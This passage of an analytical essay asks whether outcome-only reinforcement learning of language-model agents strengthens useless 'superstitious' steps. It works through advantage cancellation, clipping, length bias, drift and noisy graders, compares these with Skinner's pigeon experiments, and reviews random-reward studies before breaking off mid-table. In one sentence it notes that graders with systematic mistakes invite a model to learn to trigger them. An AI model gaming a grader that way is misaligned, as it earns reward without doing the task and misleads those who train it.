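The last factor is the same difference that measures contingency in a rat's lever pressing. If re-reading raised the pass rate from 40% to 50%, the average push would be 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021 per attempt. If it lowered the pass rate by the same amount, the push would be −0.021. The formula doesn't include the distance between the action and the reward, so on average the method responds to contingency but not to contiguity.

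Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measure the same kind of quantity for a stretch of several steps. They restore the agent to its state before the stretch and to its state after it, let it finish the task several times from each, and compare the success rates. If the agent only rereads an unchanged file during the stretch, the two rates should be about equal.

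An average push of zero doesn't remove a habit either. If the agent already re-reads files 30% of the time when reinforcement learning begins, this calculation gives no reason to expect that rate to fall.

### Is every step of a winning attempt reinforced?

Researchers often point out that outcome-only training also reinforces steps that didn't help. Mishra and colleagues write that it reinforces every token in a successful attempt equally, "including irrelevant preamble and filler". Jung and colleagues warn that uniform credit can reinforce mistakes in successful attempts. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents that write code to crop or enlarge an image. The code gets credit for a correct answer even if the agent already had that answer before it cropped the image.

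All of this describes what one winning attempt contributes to an update, but the losing attempts in the same group push the other way. Mishra and colleagues prove that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a habit that appears in every attempt gets no reinforcement from that group. For example, if all eight attempts at a task open with the same to-do list, in the same words and from the same starting prompt, the pushes on that list cancel exactly.

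Over many updates, outcome-only training does not reinforce a step that has no effect, even if the step occurs mostly in winning attempts. For example, the bug-fixing agent repeats its test after the test has passed, when the attempt is already likely to succeed. Repeated tests are therefore correlated with success, but submitting immediately would have succeeded just as often from the same point, so repeating the test gains nothing over submitting. When an attempt happens to succeed after a real mistake, the update from that attempt makes the mistake more likely, but on average updates make it less likely.

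The best evidence that such cancellation works in real models comes from training with faulty graders. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a mathematics model received reversed rewards on 40% of its questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward. Its score on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. When half the questions had reversed rewards, a right answer was no more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one, and the models learned nothing. This fits the formula, in which learning depends on the average difference a behavior makes to reward. Cancellation isn't guaranteed, however. Another model in the same experiment collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although right answers were still more likely to earn a reward. These were also short mathematics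 problems, and no one has shown that cancellation works as well over 60 steps of tool use.

Feng and colleagues note that agents trained on outcomes tend to call their tools too often. This could be because training strengthened useless calls, or because the agents already had the habit and training didn't change it.

### Where practice departs from the proof

The proof holds only on average, and training uses a limited number of attempts. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise than with one turn. A useless step can therefore become more common by chance (drift). The proof also assumes fresh samples, no clipping, no bias from length, and contexts that can change separately. Common training methods violate all of these assumptions.

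The samples have to come from the model that the program is updating. According to Yang and colleagues, programs usually generate a batch of attempts, use it for a few updates and then discard it. After the first update, the attempts come from a slightly older model. Suppose the older model re-read the file 50% of the time and the current one re-reads it 30% of the time. Without a correction, attempts that are going better than average would pull the model back toward 50%, even if re-reading is useless. Training programs correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. But the correction isn't perfect when the program reuses attempts that have already changed the model.

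Clipping limits that ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep any one batch from changing the model too much. Once a token's probability has moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update. A token with a probability of 50% can therefore rise to about 60% before the limit applies, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. Pushes that would have canceled each other may now stop at different points.

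In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with rewards decided by a coin flip, so its actions had no effect on reward. The variety of the model's output fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, although to a first approximation it should have stayed the same. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, so even rare clipping seems to matter over a whole training run. The rise without clipping suggests that the prediction of no change also depends on each update being very small, because real updates have second-order effects that the gradient leaves out.

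The original GRPO also divides each attempt's update by the number of tokens in the attempt, so a useless step changes the weight of the update by making the attempt longer, even if it doesn't change the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues show that this favors short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Suppose 37.5% of attempts at a task pass, but from a certain point the agent will pass 80% of the time, whether it takes 60 steps or pads the attempt to 80. The average advantage from that point, before any division by the standard deviation, is about 0.425. Divided by length, it is 0.0071 per step for the short version and 0.0053 for the long one, so training favors the short one. If the agent will pass only 10% of the time, the figures are −0.0046 and −0.0034, and training favors padding. The bias therefore strengthens useless steps only in attempts that are already going badly.

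*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats answers that get longer without getting more accurate as a reason to suspect the bias. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most widely used training libraries now average over all the tokens in a group of attempts instead of within each attempt. This reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because each attempt's length still counts toward the group's total.

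The last assumption, that the model can change its behavior in one context without changing it in others, is false because the same weights produce its behavior everywhere. The average update from the useless step's own tokens is still zero, but updates from useful steps elsewhere can make the useless step more or less common. For instance, if reading a file for the first time is useful, the model may learn to read files more often in general.

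### How common uniform credit is

Yang and colleagues conclude that credit assignment for language models relies on two simple defaults, sending the final reward back to every token and using one advantage for the whole attempt. The exceptions they list include PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward and gives each token its own advantage. Another, GRPO-λ, makes credit depend on distance, somewhat like a delay gradient. A third, GiGPO, is for agents and adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state in different attempts.

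Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, counts 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit more precisely, and most are meant to improve on uniform credit. Of the 56, 31 are for agents or for agents and reasoning together. But the number of published methods is weak evidence of how developers train their products. At least one commercial developer, Cursor, used the default and applied the final reward to all of its model's tokens. Jung and colleagues describe GRPO as a widely used foundation for training agents. The pure case is therefore close to ordinary practice, although the share of agents trained this way is unknown.

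### What happens to premises 1 and 3

Premise 3, that outcome-only training gives one late reward for a whole trajectory, holds more strongly than the comparison with animals would lead us to expect. The reward applies at full weight to every step, so it still affects the early steps of a 600-step task. If the agent learned like a rat, the reward would come too late to affect them.

Premise 1, that reward strengthens whatever precedes it, is true of the update from a single winning attempt but not of the average update across many attempts. On average, how much training strengthens or weakens a behavior depends on how much the behavior changes the chance of reward, so updates to incidental behavior cancel out. Uniform credit alone therefore doesn't imply that outcome-only training strengthens incidental behavior. Something must also disrupt the cancellation, such as chance, a bias in the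 training method or the effects of useful behavior on useless behavior elsewhere.

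## Superstitious behavior in pigeons and people

Premise 1 rests largely on Skinner's experiment with pigeons fed at fixed intervals, whatever they did. He concluded that their odd habits were *superstitious behavior*, incidental behavior strengthened only because it happened to precede reward. Researchers who later recorded pigeons in more detail found that the birds mostly shared the same habits. Accidental reinforcement can't easily explain this similarity, which suggests that regular feeding brings out behavior pigeons already have.

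### Food every 15 seconds

Skinner kept each pigeon at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds a clock swung a food hopper within reach for 5 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a habit so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting it. One bird turned counterclockwise, making two or three turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these habits was noticeable before the regular feeding began.

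Skinner explained the habits by a feedback loop. If a bird happens to be turning when food arrives, it turns more often, so it is more likely to be turning when food next arrives, which strengthens the habit again. Turning without getting food weakens the habit, so it builds up only if the next coincidence comes soon enough. Skinner therefore expected short intervals to work best. He added that pigeons' behavior varies little just after eating but much more ten seconds later, so a short interval makes food more likely to follow the same act twice. By his account, 15 seconds worked well and a minute much less well, although one established habit survived with two minutes between feedings.

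Skinner's explanation assumes that food strengthens behavior even when the bird would have received the food anyway. Group-relative training could not start the loop he described, because a model learns nothing from attempts that all earn the same reward.

Skinner measured very little of this. The article contains one mechanical record, from a bird that he fed once a minute for many hours. Its habit began as a sharp movement of the head and gradually became a hop from the right foot to the left. After each feeding, the bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds and then hopped rapidly until the next one. When Skinner turned off the feeder, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. It started hopping again when he turned the feeder back on. After he extinguished the hop a second time and restarted the feeder, the bird walked around the cage instead and never hopped again. We would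 expect such a change if chance determines the habit, although the record covers only one bird.

The rest of the article is verbal description. In *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Steele (2019) lists details the article omits, including the number of sessions, how close each habit came to the food, and how the habits' frequencies changed. Authors still repeat Skinner's explanation as established fact, as Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) do in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*.

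### The same habits in every bird

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept much better records. An observer sorted the birds' behavior into 16 categories and pressed a button for each. Four pigeons got food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. They received 64 deliveries a day for at least 70 days. Two of these birds later had to peck a key for their food, as did two others that had never had free food.

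Early in the interval, each bird engaged in *interim activities*, such as turning, flapping its wings or pecking the floor. On the 12-second schedule, the bird switched after six to eight seconds to a *terminal response*, which it usually continued until the food arrived. The interim activities varied from bird to bird, but all four birds ended up with the same terminal response on that schedule, pecking at the wall that held the feeder. The birds differed least in what they did just before food, which is where they should have differed most if accidents had selected the habits.

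Skinner's explanation is also hard to reconcile with how the pecking began. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, and food followed this behavior more often than any other. By Skinner's reasoning, the behavior should have grown stronger. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped and began to peck the wall. Bird 49, an inexperienced pigeon, switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked the wall in any earlier session. Making food depend on a peck at the key hardly changed the overall pattern.

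Staddon and Simmelhag favored an explanation called *stimulus substitution*, in which a signal that predicts food comes to produce the same behavior as the food itself. Here the signal was the time since the last feeding, and the behavior was pecking, which is how pigeons eat grain. The researchers admitted that the explanation doesn't cover every case. Pigeons in other laboratories had kept up habits other than pecking for long periods, and it isn't clear why a bird expecting food would peck at a wall.

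In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) reused Skinner's 15-second interval, with a larger chamber and observers who coded behavior every three seconds. In the first of their nine experiments, four pigeons behaved almost identically, and the pattern appeared within two days. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper. They then returned to the hopper wall and stayed there, stepping from side to side, scratching and bumping the wall, swinging their necks and bobbing their heads. None of them pecked the wall.

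Most of the habits Skinner reported appear somewhere in this sequence. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that he treated turning, which comes early in the interval, and head-bobbing, which comes late, as separate superstitions, though both belong to one pattern. He may also have watched the birds mainly in the first sessions, when their behavior could have been more varied.

The next four experiments, each with four birds, tested whether it mattered what the food followed.

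| What the researchers did | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What the pigeons did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then fed all four by the clock | The trained act continues, because food keeps following it | Pecking and turning faded, and the usual wall behavior replaced them |
| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted the clock | A new habit may appear, as in Skinner's hopping bird | The same wall behavior returned |
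| Gave food as soon as the bird had stayed by the hopper for three seconds | Wall behavior rises quickly | It did not rise consistently |
| Withheld food if the bird went near the hopper | Wall behavior never takes hold | All four developed it, and three later reduced it |

Reward did have some influence. The birds trained to turn moved around more afterward than those trained to peck, and withholding food for wall behavior eventually reduced it in most birds. In its place, one of those birds stood still a little to the side of the hopper, and the other two circled and bobbed toward the middle of the chamber. Pigeons in the earlier experiments had already shown both patterns, so reward seems to have shifted the birds between acts in an existing set rather than producing arbitrary new ones.

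Timberlake and Lucas obtained some pecking, but only from one of four birds of another breed and two of four birds trained for 50 days. They take this as evidence against stimulus substitution, which ought to produce pecking readily. In their view, frequent food activates the behavior pigeons use to search for food in nature. They tested this by moving the feeder to a hole in the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then spent most of their time walking around the center with their heads down, much as pigeons do when they look for scattered grain. The other two still directed much of their behavior at a wall. The researchers were not certain what purpose wall behavior serves, but they noted that it resembles the begging of young pigeons.

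Evidence from other species supports the same explanation. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes an experiment in which doves fed on a timer behaved like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging. Accidental reinforcement does not explain why habits would differ by species in this way.

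### When food stops depending on a peck

Another test starts with a pigeon trained to peck a key for food, so that food always comes right after a peck. The experimenter then delivers food at similar intervals whether or not the bird pecks. Some deliveries will still follow a peck, so accidental reinforcement should keep the bird pecking. Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that in many such experiments pecking declined instead, often nearly to zero.

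In the experiments where pigeons did keep pecking, the cause is often unclear. Several experimenters used colored lights on the key or flashing lights overhead. Even without training, pigeons will peck a key that regularly lights up before food, and they keep pecking even if each peck cancels the food. So the persistent pecking may have been a reaction to the lights.

Some results support accidental reinforcement. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, cite experiments in which rewarding a response just three times was enough to keep animals responding after the rewards stopped depending on it. Timberlake and Lucas suggest that pecking a lit key persists because it is close to a pigeon's natural feeding behavior. This fits the quick disappearance of turning in their own experiment, but wall-pecking disappeared too, so they have to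 assume that the lit key or longer training explains why key-pecking persists.

Pigeons can also tell fairly well whether they caused something. In a 1978 experiment by Killeen, a light sometimes went out because the pigeon had pecked it and sometimes went out by itself. The pigeon could then earn food by choosing one key if it had caused the change and another if it had not. The pigeons chose correctly 80% to 90% of the time. They were more likely to choose the key for having caused the change when their last peck had come shortly before it, so contiguity affected their judgment. They also favored whichever key earned them more food.

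Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pigeons and three kinds of event. The birds were most accurate when a light went out, less accurate when the chamber went dark, and least accurate when food was delivered. Eating may disrupt the memory of what came before it. The researchers conclude that an animal can act superstitiously because something biases it toward a behavior, even though it can detect that the behavior has no effect. But the poor accuracy after food means that Skinner's account could still be partly right, since it holds that food creates superstitions.

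### People with levers and buttons

Accident seems to play a larger part in some human experiments, although lasting superstitions are not common there either. Ono (1987), in *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, put 20 students one at a time in a booth with three levers and did not ask them to do anything in particular. Every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, a red lamp lit, a buzzer sounded and a counter added a point, regardless of what the students did.

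Only three students developed lasting superstitions. One repeatedly gave the levers a few short pulls followed by long ones. Another touched many things in the booth. The third responded differently depending on colored signals that had no consistent relation to the points. These habits have little in common, as we would expect if accidents had produced them. The other 17 students showed nothing so lasting, so a reward that arrives regardless of behavior doesn't reliably create a superstition, even in people who have little else to do.

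The experiment in Catania and Cutts (1963), *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, is closer to the bug-fixing agent's situation, because reward depended on one behavior and not on another. Pressing one button earned a reward every 30 seconds on average, while pressing a second button never earned anything. People often kept pressing the second button, and these presses frequently came just before a rewarded press on the first. The researchers then added a *changeover delay*, so that a press on the first button could not earn a reward until some time after the person had switched from the second. With the delay in place, people pressed the second button less or stopped pressing it.

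This is some of the best evidence for accidental reinforcement, because the useless behavior went away when the researchers changed the timing. But with a changeover delay, a press on the useless button also postpones the next reward, and people may have stopped pressing it for that reason. The same problem applies to the rats whose presses on a second lever canceled the next pellet. Catania and Cutts also saw some complex superstitions in other people who had the delay from the start. These could have been longer accidental sequences that still ended in a rewarded press, or the people could have worked out a theory about the buttons.

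People often form theories about what earns a reward, which makes human superstitions hard to interpret. Someone who gets a point just after pulling a lever twice may think "two pulls work." That rule, rather than the reward itself, then controls the behavior, and it can persist through many failures. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think this explanation is at least as plausible as direct reinforcement. They also criticize experiments that measure only what people believe. In one, people tried to keep the word "bad" off a screen, though nothing they did affected whether it appeared. Those who saw it rarely or never were the most confident that they had found a way to control it, but their confidence is little help in judging whether reward had strengthened any particular action.

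Therapists often give clients attention or treats on a timer to reduce unwanted behavior. Some have worried that these rewards would accidentally reinforce whatever the client was doing when they arrived. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, there is limited evidence that this makes unwanted behavior persist, and the effect seems to be rare and short-lived.

### The case for accidental reinforcement

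Skinner did not accept the criticism. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation reproduces, he wrote that he was "quite sure" of his original observation and had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration. He maintained that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon develops a ritual, though nobody can predict what form it will take.

Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, also questions whether the later pigeon experiments replicated Skinner's, because they focus on behavior after long training. Accidental habits might appear early and then give way to typical pigeon behavior. Timberlake and Lucas saw wall behavior within the first two days, which leaves little time for such a stage. But they also thought movements were more variable at the start, so a brief period of accidental reinforcement remains possible.

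Killeen and Pellón offered a more ambitious defense in *Adjunctive behaviors are operants* (2013), arguing that even the shared habits are *operants*, meaning that reinforcement controls them as it controls lever pressing. Adjunctive, or schedule-induced, behaviors are what animals do between regular rewards even though no reward depends on them. The best-known example is a hungry rat that drinks a lot of water between food pellets even though it isn't thirsty. The rat drinks mostly soon after one pellet, long before the next, so psychologists at first classified this drinking separately from operants.

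*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* summarizes the reasons for classing such behaviors as operants. They change with the amount, quality and frequency of the food, and experimenters can strengthen or punish them. Rats learn them about as fast as they learn to press a lever for delayed reward, and perform them in similar bursts and pauses. On this view, a reward can strengthen a behavior just by being close to it in time, but the species and the surroundings determine which behaviors occur and so can be strengthened.

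One experiment in that article tests the effect of closeness to the next pellet by giving rats a pellet every two minutes and water for only part of the interval. Rats with water in the last 30 seconds drank then, so drinking doesn't have to come right after food. But they drank less than rats with water in the first 30 seconds, even though they drank much closer to the next pellet. The article attributes this to competition from visits to the food tray, which rats also make as a pellet becomes due. That may be right, but the result does not show that closeness strengthened drinking.

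In another experiment, rats normally got a pellet every 90 seconds but could shorten the wait to 30 seconds by licking the water spout 30 times. Each was paired with a control rat that got pellets at the same times regardless of what it did. The rats that could shorten the wait licked about four times as much as their controls. Both groups licked mainly early in the interval, well before the next pellet. Contiguity alone may reinforce some licking, but most of the licking in the first group depended on its actual effect on the wait.

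Unlike Killeen and Pellón, Baum (2012) argues in *Rethinking Reinforcement* that food *induces* these behaviors, roughly as a signal brings out a response, without having to strengthen them afterward. The two accounts differ on the mechanism, but both give the animal's existing repertoire a large role. Neither supports the strongest reading of premise 1, in which reward strengthens any behavior that happens to precede it.

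### Accident or existing repertoire?

These experiments suggest a way to tell where a useless habit came from. If the habit was reinforced by accident, it depends on what the individual was doing when reward arrived, so habits should differ between individuals, and the same individual may acquire a different one if the experiment starts over. If the habit comes from a repertoire that all the individuals share, they should converge on it and return to it after an interruption. Ono's three students fit the first pattern, and Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons mostly fit the second. Escobar and Bruner's rats showed some of both, since each had its own sequence of lever presses but most favored levers close to the working one.

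The test can go wrong in either direction. Accidents can produce a shared habit if all the individuals tend to be doing the same thing when reward comes. Skinner recognized this, writing that a 15-second clock in effect rewards the limited set of things that pigeons often do 15 seconds after eating. Individuals can also differ because of breed or earlier experience rather than accidental reinforcement. Staddon and Simmelhag's birds differed most in their interim activities, which food rarely followed closely, so accidental reinforcement is a poor explanation for that variety.

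A habit can also have both sources. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons had individual styles, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more. Perhaps the basic behavior comes from the species and accidental reinforcement then shapes the details. If so, the birds should start out alike and become less alike over time. Timberlake and Lucas thought that, if anything, their birds became more alike, but they had not measured this precisely.

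Researchers could run a cleaner version of the test on language models. Pigeons differ from one another before an experiment begins, but researchers can train ten copies of the bug-fixing agent from identical weights on the same tasks, changing only the random draws. Suppose every copy starts out re-reading the settings file 30% of the time. If chance alone changes this habit, some copies should end above 30% and others below, with an average near 30%. If all ten end above it, chance is a poor explanation, because ten rises out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries if rises and falls were equally likely.

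Re-reading could increase in every copy for several reasons. It might help the agent, the training method might favor it, or training might bring out a habit the model had already learned from human-written text. Training more copies with random rewards, much as Chen and colleagues did with coin flips, would help distinguish these causes. If re-reading increased just as much in those copies, its usefulness could not be the reason.

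## When training strengthens useless behavior by chance

Updates to a useless step cancel out on average, but they never cancel completely in a real training run because the number of attempts is limited. If a useless step happens to appear mostly in successful attempts, training makes it more common. This is the closest parallel in this kind of training to Skinner's account of superstition. Chance can just as easily make the step rarer. In experiments with random rewards, the outcome depended heavily on how the models already behaved.

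### One lucky batch

Suppose the bug-fixing agent attempts a task eight times and passes four times. By luck, three of the passes but only one of the failures include a useless second reading of the settings file. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

The agent re-reads the file half the time. An attempt with the re-reading therefore pushes its log-odds by 0.5 times the advantage, and an attempt without it pushes them by −0.5 times the advantage. The average push is

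(3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.25

With a learning rate of 1, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.25, so the agent re-reads the file about 56% of the time. If re-reading has no effect, this split has a 23% chance of occurring, and so does the opposite split.

| Passes that include the re-reading | Chance | Average push | New rate of re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 1.4% | +0.50 | 62% |
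| 3 of 4 | 23% | +0.25 | 56% |
| 2 of 4 | 51% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 of 4 | 23% | −0.25 | 44% |
| 0 of 4 | 1.4% | −0.50 | 38% |

So even with four passes and four re-readings, a single update has a nearly even chance of changing the habit for no reason.

### Drift over many updates

The next batch starts from 56%, and chance can strengthen or weaken the habit again. Over many updates, the habit's strength drifts in a random walk. Geneticists also use "drift" to describe a gene variant spreading through a small population by chance.

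If the agent re-reads with probability q, one update of eight attempts typically changes the log-odds by about √(q(1 − q)/8), or 0.18 when q is 50%. After 100 updates, the typical distance from the starting log-odds is at most 1.8, which would take the probability of re-reading from 50% to about 15% or 85%.

The walk slows as the rate of re-reading approaches 0% or 100%. A typical update changes the rate by about 4 percentage points when it is 50%, by 1 point when it is 10%, and by less than 0.05 points when it is 1%. At 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no re-reading, so training can't compare attempts with and without it. The same problem arises near 100%, where nearly every attempt includes re-reading. If a habit's rate drifts close to either end, it can stay there for a very long time. This amounts to *fixation*, although the rate could in principle drift back.

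The walk has no preferred direction in log-odds, but chance alone is still more likely to entrench habits that were already common. In this simple model, a useless habit that starts at 65% has about a 60% chance of reaching 95% before it reaches 5%, while one that starts at 10% has only about a 13% chance.

At a tenth of the learning rate, a habit needs a hundred times as many updates to drift the same distance. Larger batches also slow drift, because chance effects average out within each batch. Real training makes tiny changes to billions of weights that many behaviors share, so the example shows how drift works but not how fast it would be in a real agent.

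### How large an effect has to be

A useful behavior also drifts at random, but training strengthens it on average. Suppose the behavior raises the probability of success by δ, and that half of all attempts pass and half include the behavior. If the advantage is the reward minus its average, the average push per attempt is 0.25δ, by the formula given earlier. The random push from each attempt is about 0.25 in either direction.

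Over n attempts, the steady pushes add up to 0.25δn. The random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total is only 0.25√n. The two are equal when

n = 1/δ²

A behavior that raises the success rate by 20 percentage points therefore begins to stand out from chance after about 25 attempts, while one that raises it by one point needs about 10,000. These numbers are only a rule of thumb. With that many attempts, luck still outweighs the real effect about one time in six. With four times as many, that falls to about 2%. Rare behaviors need more attempts, about five times as many if only 5% of attempts include the behavior.

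Whether 10,000 attempts is a lot depends on the training run. Mehta and colleagues used 128 attempts per round, so they would have needed about 78 rounds. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, sampled 16 answers to each of 64 math problems per round, or 1,024 answers, and would have reached 10,000 in ten rounds. But a math answer takes much less computation to produce than 60 steps of work on a codebase.

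Longer tasks leave more behaviors with effects too small for training to detect, partly because each step tends to matter less. If 60 equally important steps together took the agent from certain failure to certain success, each would add 1/60 to the chance of success, and training would need about 3,600 attempts to detect that effect. With 600 such steps, it would need about 360,000. Each attempt would also cost about ten times as much, so the same budget would buy fewer. Longer attempts also have room for more kinds of behavior, each of which can drift. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues note in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) that training on a conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 actions, counting each token as one. Earlier successes of reinforcement learning in games involved 250 to 3,000.

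Real steps differ in importance, though, and the decisive edit has a large effect on the success rate (δ) however long the task is. A tendency that appears many times in one attempt also takes fewer attempts to detect. If a single tendency to re-read files governs 20 separate choices, each with the same small effect, training needs about one-twentieth as many attempts. The effects that are still too small to detect reliably are mostly close to zero, and some of them are slightly harmful. If re-reading the settings file lowered the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, because the agent occasionally ran out of turns, it would take about a million attempts to detect this reliably.

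Drift should make copies of an agent differ in their useless habits while their success rates stay similar. There is some evidence that success rates do stay similar. *MLToolBench* (2026) describes three outcome-only training runs of an agent that develops machine-learning models. The runs started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the tasks and the random draws. After 100 updates, the agents solved 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of the test tasks. Similar success rates are expected because training selects for success, and the three agents could still have differed a lot in how often they re-read files.

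### Graders that make random mistakes

Random mistakes by the grader move the line further. Gupta and Joshi explain that such mistakes multiply the learning signal by

J = 1 − (share of failures the grader passes) − (share of successes it fails)

Grading errors in effect shrink δ to Jδ, so by the same rule of thumb the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of 1/J². If a grader misjudges 20% of failures and 20% of successes, J is 0.6 and training needs about 2.8 times as many attempts. If it misjudges 40% of each, J is 0.2 and training needs 25 times as many. An effect of one percentage point would then take 250,000 attempts to distinguish from chance.

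This helps explain how the mathematics model described earlier still learned when 40% of its questions had reversed rewards. An accurate grader's reward depends entirely on whether the answer is correct, so δ is 1, and even with a J of 0.2 the signal can be distinguished from noise after about 25 attempts. Small improvements in method would be much harder to learn from a grader with this many errors.

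*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested random grading mistakes on arithmetic problems, with 256 attempts per update. The grader accepted 20% or 50% of incorrect answers, or rejected the same share of correct ones. Training took longer but ended at a similar level of performance. Random mistakes did more harm in other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review. In one, reversing the reward for 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another, with a fixed amount of training and no clipping, random mistakes lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Slower learning can mean a worse final model if training stops on schedule.

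Random grading mistakes make it harder to separate slightly useful behavior from useless behavior. They don't create a superstition in any particular direction, because they don't favor re-reading a file over carrying on. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long tasks with faulty graders, so all of this evidence comes from shorter problems.

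### Rewards decided by a coin flip

If a grader rejects half of all correct answers and accepts half of all wrong ones, J is zero and the reward doesn't depend on the answer. This is the closest counterpart to Skinner's procedure, in which rewards arrived regardless of behavior. The main difference is that in training, each unrewarded attempt makes the behavior in it less likely.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, by giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward, whether it was right or wrong. After 300 updates, the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. When the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, the model improved at different speeds but still gained 15 to 20 points. With no rewards, it didn't change.

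As the score rose, the model also wrote Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. With random rewards, this figure eventually reached 95.6%. The habit was useful for this model, whose answers were right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. But a coin flip determined the reward regardless of whether the answer was right, so the habit had no effect on reward during training.

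Other families of models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Llama models from Meta and OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly didn't have a helpful coding habit to strengthen. Writing code more often could not help one version of OLMo 2, which already wrote code in 98% of its answers and was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without.

### Clipping, contamination or strength

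Shao and colleagues suspected that the cause was clipping, which halts increases in a rare token's probability much sooner than in a common token's. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper limit, so lucky rewards can keep raising its probability. When the researchers removed clipping, neither the code habit nor the score rose reliably over 650 updates. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation less cautiously than in the original.

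Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Their scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary, unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They agree that clipping makes the model's output less varied, but they don't think this explains the higher scores. Both groups found that results without clipping differed widely from run to run. Some of Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs reached high scores by luck, so either result could easily come from a small number of runs.

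Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. A Llama model completed 3.8%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a set released after it was. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds the hypothesis that random rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

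The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowers the model's score, and that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should be credited with better reasoning only if it at least beats ordinary prompting of the untrained model. Shao and colleagues' own data support this objection. Putting a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler before each question raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 68.8%, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

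Chen and colleagues don't think contamination is the whole explanation, because a stronger Llama model, trained to imitate a reasoning model, also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 updates, then fell sharply when training became unstable. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may have seen the test problems, didn't improve as much. Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that random rewards can reinforce.

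That argument explains why strong models are more stable, but not why they should improve. Luck can shift a lot of credit from right answers to wrong ones when 8 of 16 answers in a group are right, but much less when 14 are. But in Chen and colleagues' own formulas, random rewards on average remove all of the advantage that right answers would have had under a correct grader, so there is no average push toward right answers, however strong the model is. Shao and colleagues had made the same point more simply, noting that if most rewarded answers are right, most penalized answers are right too.

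### Same answers, same rewards, different results

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it learns from. They used two saved copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training on text and one from shortly afterward, when its developers had begun training it on more selective material. The researchers collected a set of arithmetic answers from each copy, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both copies on each set with the same rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each set.

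| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier copy | Average gain, later copy |
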